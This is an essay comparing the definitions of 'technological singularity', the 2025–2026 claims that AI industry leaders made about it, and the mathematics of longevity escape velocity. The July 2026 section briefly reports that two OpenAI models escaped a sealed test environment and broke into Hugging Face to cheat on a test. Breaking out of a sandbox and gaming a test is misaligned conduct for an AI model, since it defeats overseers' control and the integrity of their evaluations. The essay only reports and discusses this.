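- In the automated world, machines do all work as well as competent people but never better, and the economy doubles every few months.
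- In the enhanced world, biologists raise human intelligence far above its present limits, but nobody builds a thinking machine.
- In the exponential world, technology keeps doubling in power at a steady rate for ever.

| Definition | Slow | Automated | Enhanced | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Finite-time singularity | No | If growth keeps speeding up | Not necessarily | No |
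| Intelligence explosion | No | No | If enhanced people quickly improve the methods | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes | If machine ability keeps growing too |
| Prediction horizon, in Vinge's sense | Yes | No | Yes, for people without enhancement | Only if superhuman minds appear |
| Phase transition | If machines take control | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Eden and colleagues: acceleration and discontinuity | No | Yes | If progress accelerates | No |
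| Eden: the same, with superintelligence | No | No | If progress accelerates | No |

The slow world is possible if each improvement is so much harder than the last that more intelligent machines only just keep progress steady. Sandberg calls this kind of event a "linear takeover". It could still surprise people. If machines gain one point of ability a year and the whole human range is five points wide, machines could be less able than every human for decades and then overtake all of them within five years. Superintelligence would have arrived without acceleration, so this world meets neither of Eden's definitions. This is awkward because many people would regard machines far more intelligent than humanity as the clearest case of a singularity.

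Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers resembles the automated world. As Sandberg describes it, the economy grows at least ten times as fast once machines can replace people, partly because factories can make machines to meet demand while people take years to grow up. The speedup does not require better ideas or superhuman machines. Growth is still exponential, so this version of the automated world has no finite-time singularity.

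A 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff does have one. He supposed that machines with roughly human ability join the community of computer scientists, and that a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. His assumptions lead to the equation

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

where C is the size of the community, counting people and machines, as a multiple of the original human one. C′ is its rate of growth, R is the rate at which spending adds machines at the start, and A measures how quickly the original community makes computing cheaper. The C² term gives the same kind of feedback as von Foerster's population equation.

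Suppose the original community doubles computing power per dollar every four years. If spending at first adds machines equal to the whole community each year, C reaches infinity in less than five years. If it adds only 1 per cent of that, C takes about 21 years. The number of researchers explodes, but no single machine has to be more intelligent than a person. However, a very large group of ordinary minds working together might count as one superhuman mind, much like the networks that Vinge thought might "wake up", and the automated world would then contain a superintelligence.

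Writers who otherwise agree differ on whether the enhanced world contains a singularity. On Vinge's account it does, because his fourth route was biological, although a note in a later printing of his paper adds that this route also depends indirectly on better computers. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* excludes the enhanced world because it defines the singularity as a break that AI triggers.

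Whether the enhanced world has an intelligence explosion depends partly on how the term is defined. Good wrote about machines, but Yudkowsky's version includes people who use brain implants to design better implants. The philosopher David Pearce, in a chapter of Eden's 2012 book, describes humans as "recursively self-improving organic robots" who will rewrite their own genetic code. If each improvement had to wait 25 years for a new generation to grow up, this feedback would be too slow to call an explosion, since four rounds would take a century.

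The exponential world comes closest to Kurzweil's picture, but it cannot last if growth requires ever more matter or space. Even a civilization spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which any exponential curve eventually overtakes. Sandberg thinks knowledge or culture might have no such limit. Even then, the curve would have no special point, as Tim Tyler objects in *The Singularity is Nonsense*. Kurzweil can answer that his singularity is the period when change becomes fast enough to transform human life irreversibly, but its date would still depend on the threshold chosen for "fast enough".

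Only a few of the definitions imply any of the others. An intelligence explosion that goes far enough produces superintelligence, and a quantity that approaches infinity at a definite date must accelerate before then. But neither superintelligence nor acceleration implies the other, as the slow world and the automated world show.

Some writers nevertheless assume that the different kinds of singularity will occur together. John Smart's definition, which Danaylov quotes, lists three changes: technology develops without human help, surpasses human minds, or improves itself almost instantly. Smart adds that if any one of these comes first, the others will soon follow. That may be true, but it is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

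### Too vague to use, or a family of hypotheses

The simplest objection to the word is that its meanings are inconsistent. Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, calls it "overloaded with multiple contradictory meanings". The four worlds support this, since each contains a singularity by some definitions and not by others. Danaylov, who likes the concept, concludes from his own list of definitions that people use the term to show or hide their ignorance.

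Vagueness also makes it easy to switch definitions during an argument. A writer can show that computing is getting steadily cheaper, present this as evidence that "the singularity" is on course, and then discuss the singularity as the arrival of superhuman minds. The evidence supports accelerating change, not superintelligence, but readers may not notice the switch because the writer uses the same word for both.

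A participant in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* argued that nobody should use the word unless something goes to infinity. This is less convincing, because words often take on meanings that go beyond their technical origins, and the rule would exclude almost everything that people call a technological singularity. Still, Sandberg notes that the mathematical association has led people to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible, although most versions involve no infinite quantity.

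However, hypotheses grouped under a vague name can still be precise. "Cancer" covers many diseases with different causes, but doctors can test for each one. Several singularity hypotheses are specific enough to be proved wrong, as von Foerster's equation for world population was. Eden and his co-editors tried to encourage this precision by asking contributors exactly what they were claiming and how anyone could refute it.

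Some of these definitions are easier to test than others. Sandberg thought historical data could help test accelerating change, inflection points and infinite growth, but probably not an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research have since made the intelligence explosion partly testable. Forecasters can examine the prediction horizon by recording predictions and scoring them later. A phase transition remains the hardest to test, because there is often no agreed quantity to measure.

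The case for treating the singularity as a family of hypotheses is stronger, provided that writers say which one they mean. "The singularity will arrive by 2045" is too vague to test, but a claim that machines will outperform the best people in nearly all intellectual work by 2045 can be tested. The family also needs a limit, or the term could cover any dramatic advance. Danaylov quotes the writer Michael Anissimov, who wanted to restrict the term to greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress and added "No life extension". Neither Yudkowsky's schools nor Sandberg's nine meanings include the medical turning point that some writers on ageing call a singularity.

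## How the word was adopted, dropped and revived

Organizations began to use "singularity" as a name while writers were still working out what it meant. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute used the word to mean an intelligence explosion. According to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute had long argued that self-improving AI could destroy humanity, perhaps only as a side effect of using resources that people need to survive, such as carbon or oxygen.

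In 2006 the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference with about 25 speakers over two days. *Singularity Summit*, by MIRI (the institute's later name), lists topics including AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, regenerative medicine and "the Singularity". The singularity was thus only one of the conference's subjects, and talks on longer life reached the same audience as talks on AI.

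Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. A press release from Singularity University (2012) describes its mission as teaching leaders to use "exponentially advancing technologies" against humanity's great problems. Its subjects included energy, biotechnology, entrepreneurship and design, and its early sponsors included Google, Nokia and Genentech, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Singularity University*. The mission and subjects reflect accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense, and a student could accept them without believing that machines would ever surpass people.

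### The retreat

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the institute's Summit, brand and web domain. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said in the press release that the word's meaning "has broadened" since 2000. He promised that the institute would take a new name to avoid confusion between the two organizations. After twelve years of building a movement, the institute wanted to spend more of its money on research. It put most of the proceeds into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", which would work on making superhuman AI safe.

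The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013) gave mostly practical reasons for the change. The sale required a new name, and market research helped the institute choose one. Staff and supporters liked the old name, and the mission of making smarter-than-human intelligence benefit society stayed the same. However, the market research suggested that the old name was a handicap, since researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI did not report how many researchers said so, or whether they had the word "singularity" in mind.

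After the sale, the organization that studied self-improving machines no longer had "singularity" in its name, but the one that taught about accelerating technology still did.

Bostrom argued against using the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide readership. He wrote that people used it confusedly in many different senses, and that it had acquired a techno-utopian, almost millenarian aura. Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more precise terms.

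Other people who worked on AI safety did the same. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, notes that researchers who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, known as the alignment community, no longer use the word much. They speak instead of an intelligence explosion, or of a "hard" or "soft" takeoff. These narrower terms let them separate questions that "singularity" had combined. Paul Christiano, for instance, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a "slow takeoff", by which he means continuous growth that eventually becomes very fast. AISafety.info warns, however, that different people have used these terms with overlapping and sometimes changing meanings.

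### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Most of the people who revived the word were heads of AI companies. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He never defined "singularity" in it. He took "event horizon" from the comparison with a black hole, and "takeoff" and "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" from the intelligence explosion. His "merge" of people and machines resembles Kurzweil's.

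Overall, Altman's essay describes accelerating change in which wonders become routine, people adapt, and progress follows "one smooth curve". A smooth exponential curve has no point that marks a horizon. Altman also forecast what would come after the horizon, including AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, so he could not have been using "event horizon" to mean the limit of prediction.

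The phrase makes more sense if it means only a point of no return. *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, in The Week, quotes Bostrom's observation that someone who falls into a black hole can drift across the event horizon while everything still seems the same. This would reconcile Altman's horizon with his gentle curve, but it would also make the claim impossible to check at the time, because life would look the same just before and just after the crossing. Zvi Mowshowitz was more worried by the essay's tone. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he complained that the essay tried to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when he thought that by default it would not be.

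Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that people were at "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, reports that Google had debated the line beforehand. Hassabis told Albergotti that, in his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in". Later that week, in a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published, he instead described the singularity as the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030.

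Hassabis's first explanation implies that people are already in the singularity, but his second implies that they are still approaching it, which fits "foothills" better. Of the standard definitions, his usage is closest to a phase transition, since he expects "a new human era". He mentioned neither self-improvement nor minds far beyond the human level. He put the change at ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. A change of that size would have to show up in some economic statistic within a decade or so, though Hassabis is impatient with economists who ask why AI isn't visible in GDP.

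Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has used the word most often and most loosely. In January 2026 he said on Diamandis's podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". According to LaPresse (2026), he called it a point of no return, like an event horizon, but also described it as exponential acceleration that takes AI past human intelligence. A few weeks later Fortune (2026) quoted his reaction to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. He wrote that it was "just the very early stages of the singularity" and that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. He seems to be measuring progress by energy, which none of the usual definitions does.

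Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes a post from the summer in which Musk gave as his reason that "AI is already superhuman at many things." This is true. By then, OpenAI had told officials that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But being superhuman at many things falls well short of being superhuman at nearly all intellectual work.

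On 22 November Musk went further. *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum post (srmanuel, 2026), reports that he greeted a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software with "Welcome to the singularity". Better driving software fits no definition of the singularity, for the same reason that a chess program does not count as superintelligence. He also wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", which Mark (2026) also quotes in *Elon Musk*. This is the most testable of these claims because it names a threshold. Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own staff's work showed that the claim was false of the models outsiders could test.

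Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential" to "singularity", according to Axios. The phrase "AI exponential" refers only to accelerating change.

### In the singularity, then on its eve

On 25 July 2026, a podcast released an interview in which Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on the test. News outlets had to explain the word to their readers, and they chose different meanings:

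- ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) told readers that AI had reached the point where it could improve itself.
- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explained it as AI that surpasses humans.
- Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described a threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance.

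These are the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and the prediction horizon. Altman endorsed none of them in the remarks the outlets quoted.

On 6 December, less than five months later, another podcast released an interview in which Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also asked for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that they can still "make good predictions about the future". He was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong. The table compares his two statements under each of the main meanings.

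| Meaning | "In the singularity" (July) | "On the eve of the singularity" (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | True, if the recent pace was fast enough to count | False, because it had already begun |
| Intelligence explosion | Unproven, because people still directed the research | Possible |
| Emergence of superintelligence | False | Possible |
| Prediction horizon | Doubtful, because Altman was still predicting a "hugely positive" outcome | Possible, and close to what he described |

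Altman described the singularity as under way in July and as about to begin in December. Both statements can't be true under a single meaning of the word unless the singularity ended in between. Counting the 2025 essay, his claims moved backwards, from past the horizon to inside the singularity to the day before it, while the models kept improving.

Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have meant accelerating change in July and full recursive self-improvement in December. He may also have been speaking loosely. Without a definition, listeners cannot tell which, and he never has to admit he was wrong.

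The difference matters because limits on how far AI self-improvement may go make much more sense before it starts than afterwards. A reader of ABC's report in July would have believed that self-improving AI was already here, yet in December Altman treated full self-improvement as something nobody had started. The same undefined word was used first to announce something "awesome for the world" and then to support a request for controls.

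### The dissent

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter judged Altman's July claim by what they take to be Vinge's definition, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and improve themselves. They found that AI did neither. A model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it, and people start every round of training.

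The point about fixed settings is weaker than it looks, because Good's argument requires a machine to design a better successor, which it could do without changing itself. Human control of the process is a better objection, though it weakens as AI takes over more of the research. Riemer and Peter also reject the single scale of intelligence that Chalmers adopted as a simplification. If they are right, the claim that machines have surpassed people becomes as hard to refute as to confirm.

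Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI in the singularity would set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's conditions describe independence more than intelligence, and most definitions don't include them. Good's definition, for example, would include a superintelligence that did exactly what it was told.

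In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus went through several definitions, arguing that people can still switch AI off, have not merged with it and can still see some way into the future. Good's definition requires more than AGI. Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage had set ten tasks as a test of AGI, such as writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, and by Marcus's count, made before OpenAI released Astra, AI could do at most two. He also pointed to employers who had cut jobs because of AI and were quietly hiring again. This is evidence against large economic effects so far, but no standard definition of the singularity involves employment. Marcus's complaint that none of the chief executives had defined the word is more convincing than his forecast that no singularity will come this decade.

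Some of the missing abilities have begun to appear. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, thought in May that AI still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. AI has since produced such breakthroughs in mathematics. It still could not learn from experience when Bostrom spoke that summer. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compared current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

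The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve has no special point. Altman likewise wrote in his 2025 essay that such a curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, but he used this to reassure readers that living through the change will feel manageable.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer* reports that he thinks no researcher has any reasonable ability to create a "god AI". Yet in September 2026 he announced that Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third such announcement. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but he left out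 that test in September.

Whether Huang contradicts himself depends on how "singularity" is defined. If it is the era around the arrival of AGI, as Hassabis holds, it has begun by Huang's own account. But Huang can accept AGI and still reject the singularity if the word means an intelligence explosion.

Financial markets are a separate test of the economic versions of the claim. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each percentage point of extra expected growth should add about one point to real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Growth of 10 per cent would mean real rates near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI infrastructure, but Halperin considers this nowhere near a singularity. He also cited a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term US government bond yields fell on average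 by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

Investors can be wrong, so this is evidence only of what they expect. Altman's December interview also contains a possible reply. He expects AI to push prices down so far that GDP may fall while people's lives improve. Growth figures could then miss the change, but someone who holds this view needs to name another measure that would show it.

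### Motive and guesswork

Many people in this dispute suspect other people's motives, though these suspicions are guesses. The title of Hong's (2026) Fortune article, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, comes from Huang's comment on AI leaders who warn of disaster. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Hassabis suspects that the need to raise money explains some of the industry's messages. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic were talking nonsense "to keep the hype afloat".

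Their commercial interests are easier to document. Musk's January remarks came as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Hassabis's line came at the end of more than two hours of product announcements. According to Axios, investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company called Recursive Superintelligence. Speakers could therefore profit from the idea, though this doesn't show that they spoke for that reason.

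Self-interest explains other facts less well. Hassabis's interviewer at Stanford had heard that Google's press team might not have been happy with the line. Hassabis said he used it because society has little time to prepare. Altman's December proposal would restrict his own company's research. Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent on the first trading day after Huang declared AGI. These facts don't rule out self-interest, because a company may want regulation and a sales pitch can fail.

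A speaker's record is a better basis for judging claims than a theory about motive. Electrek (2026) sees Musk's claims as an attempt to attach Tesla to enthusiasm about AI while its car sales fall. It also points out that he predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. The missed date is a reason to discount his announcements even if he was sincere.

Crowcroft also blames the hype on "deliberate confusion" with another idea, that people will upload their minds to computers and become immortal, but he gives no evidence that the confusion was deliberate. The Singularity Summits had put AI and regenerative medicine on the same programme years before OpenAI existed, so people could have come to confuse the two ideas without anyone intending it.

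## The point at which life lengthens faster than time passes

Some writers on ageing use "singularity" to mean the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to people's remaining life for every year that passes. This gives the term an exact threshold, which most meanings of "technological singularity" lack.

### From *Holy Fire* to the Methuselarity

The American science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling used the word in this sense in his 1996 novel *Holy Fire*. Shalizi's *Rejuvenile Delinquent* describes the novel's late twenty-first century, in which careful, healthy people in their seventies and older hold power and good citizens earn better health care. An experimental treatment gives Mia Ziemann, a 94-year-old medical economist, the body of a 20-year-old. According to Rapid Transmission's review, *Holy Fire*, the singularity in this world comes when a year's improvement in techniques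 can extend a person's life by at least a year. This is the reviewer's paraphrase, and Sterling's own wording may differ.

*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) put a number on the threshold and called it "actuarial escape velocity". Aubrey de Grey, a British biologist of ageing who had earlier worked in AI research, compared growing old with jumping off a cliff. Gravity shortens the jumper's remaining life, and an upward jet lengthens it. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the jumper away for good. De Grey and David Gobel, who co-founded the Methuselah Foundation to support research on ageing, helped popularize the now common name "longevity escape velocity".

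Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits, including ageing), wrote about a "longevity singularity" on his blog, Amor Mundi. In *Aubrey de Grey, Technological Immortalism, and the Idea of a Longevity Singularity* (2008), he defined it as a date after which average life expectancy keeps rising by one year per year. He said he had found the term in Sterling's writing.

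De Grey coined "Methuselarity" for the moment at which people reach escape velocity, after Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. The word first appeared in his essay *The Singularity and the Methuselarity* (2009), in a book edited by Renata Bushko. Commentators had noticed that his forecast resembled those of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, and he wrote the essay to compare the Methuselarity with the singularity.

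### How fast the risk of death would have to fall

An adult's risk of dying within a year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this kind of pattern in 1825, and it still holds over most of adult life. As a formula, the yearly risk at age x is

m(x) = Ae^(bx)

where A sets the overall level, e is the base of natural logarithms and b measures how steeply risk rises with age. For a doubling every eight years, b is (ln 2)/8, or about 0.087.

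Suppose that medicine lowers the risk at every age at the same steady rate r. After t years the formula becomes

m(x, t) = Ae^(bx − rt) = Ae^(b(x − (r/b)t))

The second form shows that t years of progress reduce risk as much as making everyone (r/b)t years younger would. If risk falls by 2 per cent a year, r/b is 0.02/0.087, or about 0.23, so each year of medical progress offsets about twelve weeks of ageing.

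People go on ageing in the meantime. Someone aged x₀ at the start is aged x₀ + t after t years, and has a risk of

Ae^(bx₀) × e^((b − r)t)

Without medical progress, this person's risk would be 32 times as high after forty years. If the risk at each age fell by 2 per cent a year, this person's risk would still be about 14 times as high. It stops rising only when r equals b, which requires the risk at each age to fall by about 8 per cent a year. Medicine then halves the risk at each age every eight years, which cancels out the doubling caused by ageing.

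De Grey estimated that death rates would have to fall by about 10 per cent a year for life to lengthen faster than time passes. He based this figure on the difference in death rates between consecutive ages in the range where most people die, and it implies that the risk of death in that range doubles about every seven years. He complained that economists who wrote about longer lives had not considered what would happen if death rates fell by more than 2 per cent a year.

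Sterling and Carrico described the threshold in terms of added years of life, and Carrico's version uses average life expectancy. That average can rise by a year in a year even if adults age as before. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, give the example of people born in 1902, who lived on average 1.08 years longer than people born in 1901. Fewer deaths before the age of five accounted for 0.40 years of that gain, and lower death rates after sixty for only 0.20. Carrico's condition that the rise must continue excludes such cases, because child deaths cannot fall below zero.

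### Constant risk is not immortality

Rapid Transmission's review sums up Sterling's threshold as "genetically altered immortality", but the formula for survival at a constant risk does not support this. If a person's yearly risk of death stays at m, the chance of surviving another t years is e^(−mt), and the mean remaining life is 1/m. The mean remaining life therefore depends on the age at which the risk stops rising. The table is based on an assumed yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 at age 35, which is roughly right for a rich country, doubling every eight years after that.

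| Age when risk stops rising | Yearly risk of death | Mean remaining life | Chance of living another 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 59 | 1 in 125 | 125 years | 45% |
| 83 | 1 in 16 | 16 years | Less than 0.2% |

Even among the 35-year-olds, half would die within about 700 years. The 83-year-olds would stay as frail as they were, and most would die within a couple of decades.

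De Grey similarly argued in 2004 that people who received the first treatments barely in time would spend many years frail and at high risk, and would probably live no more than 20 to 30 years longer than their parents. People slightly younger would never become frail. He calculated that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

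If risk falls faster than the threshold requires, the risks a person faces over all future time add up to a finite total, m/(r − b), so the chance of never dying is e^(−m/(r − b)). For the 35-year-old in the table, if r exceeds b by 0.01, that chance is 90 per cent and the mean remaining life is infinite. At the threshold itself the mean is only 1,000 years, so the jump to infinity is a singularity in the mathematical sense. As with von Foerster's population curve, the infinity is a sign that the equation leaves something out. In the equation, every cause of death keeps declining for ever, but treatments for ageing do not prevent car crashes. If accidents alone kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, mean remaining life cannot exceed 2,000 years.

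Carrico reached the same conclusion without mathematics. He pointed out that a rise in average life expectancy doesn't guarantee any particular person a longer life. People would still die from accidents, suicide, violence, new diseases and treatments that interact badly, and he expected that only a lucky few would have access to the treatments.

### Why de Grey expects the task to get easier

De Grey's case for sustaining an 8 per cent fall every year for centuries depends on repairing the damage that ageing causes, which he sorts into seven categories, rather than only slowing it. He argued in 2004 that treatments which added 30 per cent to healthy life would give their first users about 20 more years. Researchers could use that time to develop a second generation of treatments, which would give the same people time to wait for a third.

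He also argued that the necessary rate of improvement in treatments declines after the Methuselarity. Suppose, for example, that a woman can tolerate 40 more units of damage and accumulates one unit a year. If new treatments halve her rate of accumulation every 20 years, she survives indefinitely, because her additional damage of 20 + 10 + 5 + … units never exceeds 40. If the halvings come every ten years instead, then after the first she has 30 units left and accumulates half a unit a year, so a halving every 30 years would be enough from then on. After the second, a halving every 50 years would be enough, and after the third, every 90 years.

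In the earlier formula, better repair makes b smaller. If a treated person's risk doubles every 16 years instead of every eight, an offsetting fall of about 4 per cent a year is enough to keep it constant. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that de Grey told that year's Singularity Summit that doubling the power of the treatments every 42 years would be more than enough. He thought the hardest part would be over once people were living past about 120, the current maximum.

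The example assumes that researchers can always achieve the next halving. In a 2006 talk, reproduced in IEET's *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), de Grey acknowledged that "we are only as strong as our weakest link". One fatal kind of damage that nobody could repair would stop the process. Some kinds may also appear only at ages nobody has yet reached, which would give researchers little warning.

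Advocates of repair often compare the body to a vintage car kept on the road for a century. Carrico replied that nobody has ever made even a toy wagon last for thousands of years. He also suspected that the word "ageing" covers many different processes rather than a single thing that medicine could defeat.

De Grey's main historical evidence is aviation. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he argued that fundamental breakthroughs are unpredictable but that the refinements that follow are "remarkably predictable". Inventors failed to fly for centuries, but according to Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, Charles Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the first powered flight. The first commercial jetliner followed 22 years later, and the supersonic Concorde 20 years after that. These intervals are close to the 20 years that the first treatments would have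 to provide.

The comparison also weakens de Grey's case, because Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and airlines have never replaced it with anything faster. He conceded in 2006 that progress in flight had stalled because people "can't be bothered". He expects research on ageing to be different, since anyone who had reached escape velocity would have a strong reason to keep paying for it. That is plausible, but motivation would not help if the next treatment were much harder to develop than the last.

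### How the Methuselarity differs from the singularity

De Grey advised the Singularity Institute, and his 2006 talk for the first Singularity Summit was about how the singularity differs from escape velocity. He described the singularity as a "phase change" in the rate of progress, after which people could not foresee even what kind of technology was coming. He called escape velocity "a rather less dramatic phenomenon" and thought it much more likely.

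An intelligence explosion requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the output, and escape velocity requires each year of research to add more than a year of life. Both processes therefore have a break-even point beyond which they can sustain themselves. Past that point, an intelligence explosion speeds up because each improvement brings the next one sooner. After the Methuselarity, however, each improvement gives people more time to wait for the next one, so medical progress could slow down without anyone losing what they had gained.

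The Methuselarity also does not depend on superhuman intelligence. De Grey's plan relies on human researchers refining their treatments, although he noted that intelligent machines might speed up the work. He thought progress would still accelerate, though more slowly, if nobody had ever invented computers. The Methuselarity does not imply a prediction horizon either. People might live for centuries in a world that changed at an ordinary pace, and actuaries could still forecast how many would die each year.

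The Methuselarity is therefore not a technological singularity by most of the definitions compared. It comes closest to a phase transition, since a society in which nobody grew frail would differ greatly from any that has existed. But it could happen without the acceleration that Eden and colleagues required in 2012 or the superintelligence that Eden added later.

De Grey was cautious about dates. In 2004 he wrote that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100. In 2006 he gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years if the research was well funded in its first decade. His most testable forecast was that within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year, scientists could probably triple the remaining lifespan of mice that were already two-thirds of the way through their lives. The ten years ended in 2014 without such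 a result. Because the forecast depended on funding, the failure does not refute it, but nobody has shown that the repair strategy works as a whole even in mice.

### How fast lives are lengthening

Life expectancy in the leading countries rose steadily for more than 170 years. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, trace the world record from 46 years for Swedish women in 1840 to 87 for Japanese women in 2016. They put the pace at almost two and a half years per decade, or six hours per day. At that rate, medicine and better living conditions added about a quarter of a year to life expectancy for each year that passed.

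Until 1950, most of the rise in life expectancy came from fewer deaths among infants, children and younger adults, which is weak evidence about ageing. A more informative measure is how far the risk of death has shifted to older ages. In 2016, a Frenchwoman of 70 had the same risk as a Frenchwoman of 59 had in 1966, a shift of 11 years in fifty. At escape velocity, the shift would have been fifty years, and her risk would have matched that of a 20-year-old in 1966. Across the ages and countries that Vaupel and colleagues compared, the average shift was about ten years, a fifth of what escape velocity requires. For people of 90, it was only about six years.

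Swedish women of 85 had a 17 per cent chance of dying within a year in 1950 and a 7 per cent chance in 2018. The risk fell by an average of about 1.3 per cent a year. If it had fallen by 8.3 per cent a year, it would have been about 1 in 2,000 by 2018.

Recent progress has been slower. In 2024 Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and his colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* of life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Gains slowed almost everywhere except Hong Kong and South Korea, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible in this century* (2024) quotes the researchers' view that it would be optimistic to expect 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent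 of men to reach 100 in most countries this century.

Olshansky's team called radical life extension "implausible" in this century, but they defined "radical" as a gain of 0.3 years per year, which is ordinary twentieth-century progress and less than a third of escape velocity. They also calculated how far death rates must fall to add one more year to life expectancy. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on Lifespan.io, gives their results as 9.5 per cent for men, starting from 82 years, and 20.3 per cent for women, starting from 88. The figure for men is close to the 8 per cent that the simple formula gives. The figure for women is more than twice as high, which suggests that the formula understates the difficulty for the people who already live longest.

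Andrade and colleagues studied the same question by year of birth, which shows how long people actually live, rather than by combining death rates from a single year. Among 23 rich countries, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, many of whom are still alive, the forecast rise is between 0.22 and 0.29 years, depending on which of six methods is used. No group born in these years is forecast to live to 100 on average.

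Andrade and colleagues tested forecasting methods on people born between 1919 and 1938. Some methods underestimated these earlier gains, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. Doubling the predicted improvement at every age did not restore the old pace either.

This slowdown is weaker evidence about escape velocity than it appears. In Switzerland, which Andrade and colleagues examined, 54 per cent of the slowdown came from children under five, who now die so rarely that their death rate can fall little further. The contribution from people over 60 hardly changed, falling from 0.11 to 0.09 years per year of birth. Progress against death in old age has therefore not collapsed, but it was never close to the rate escape velocity requires.

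### Whether past trends can settle the matter

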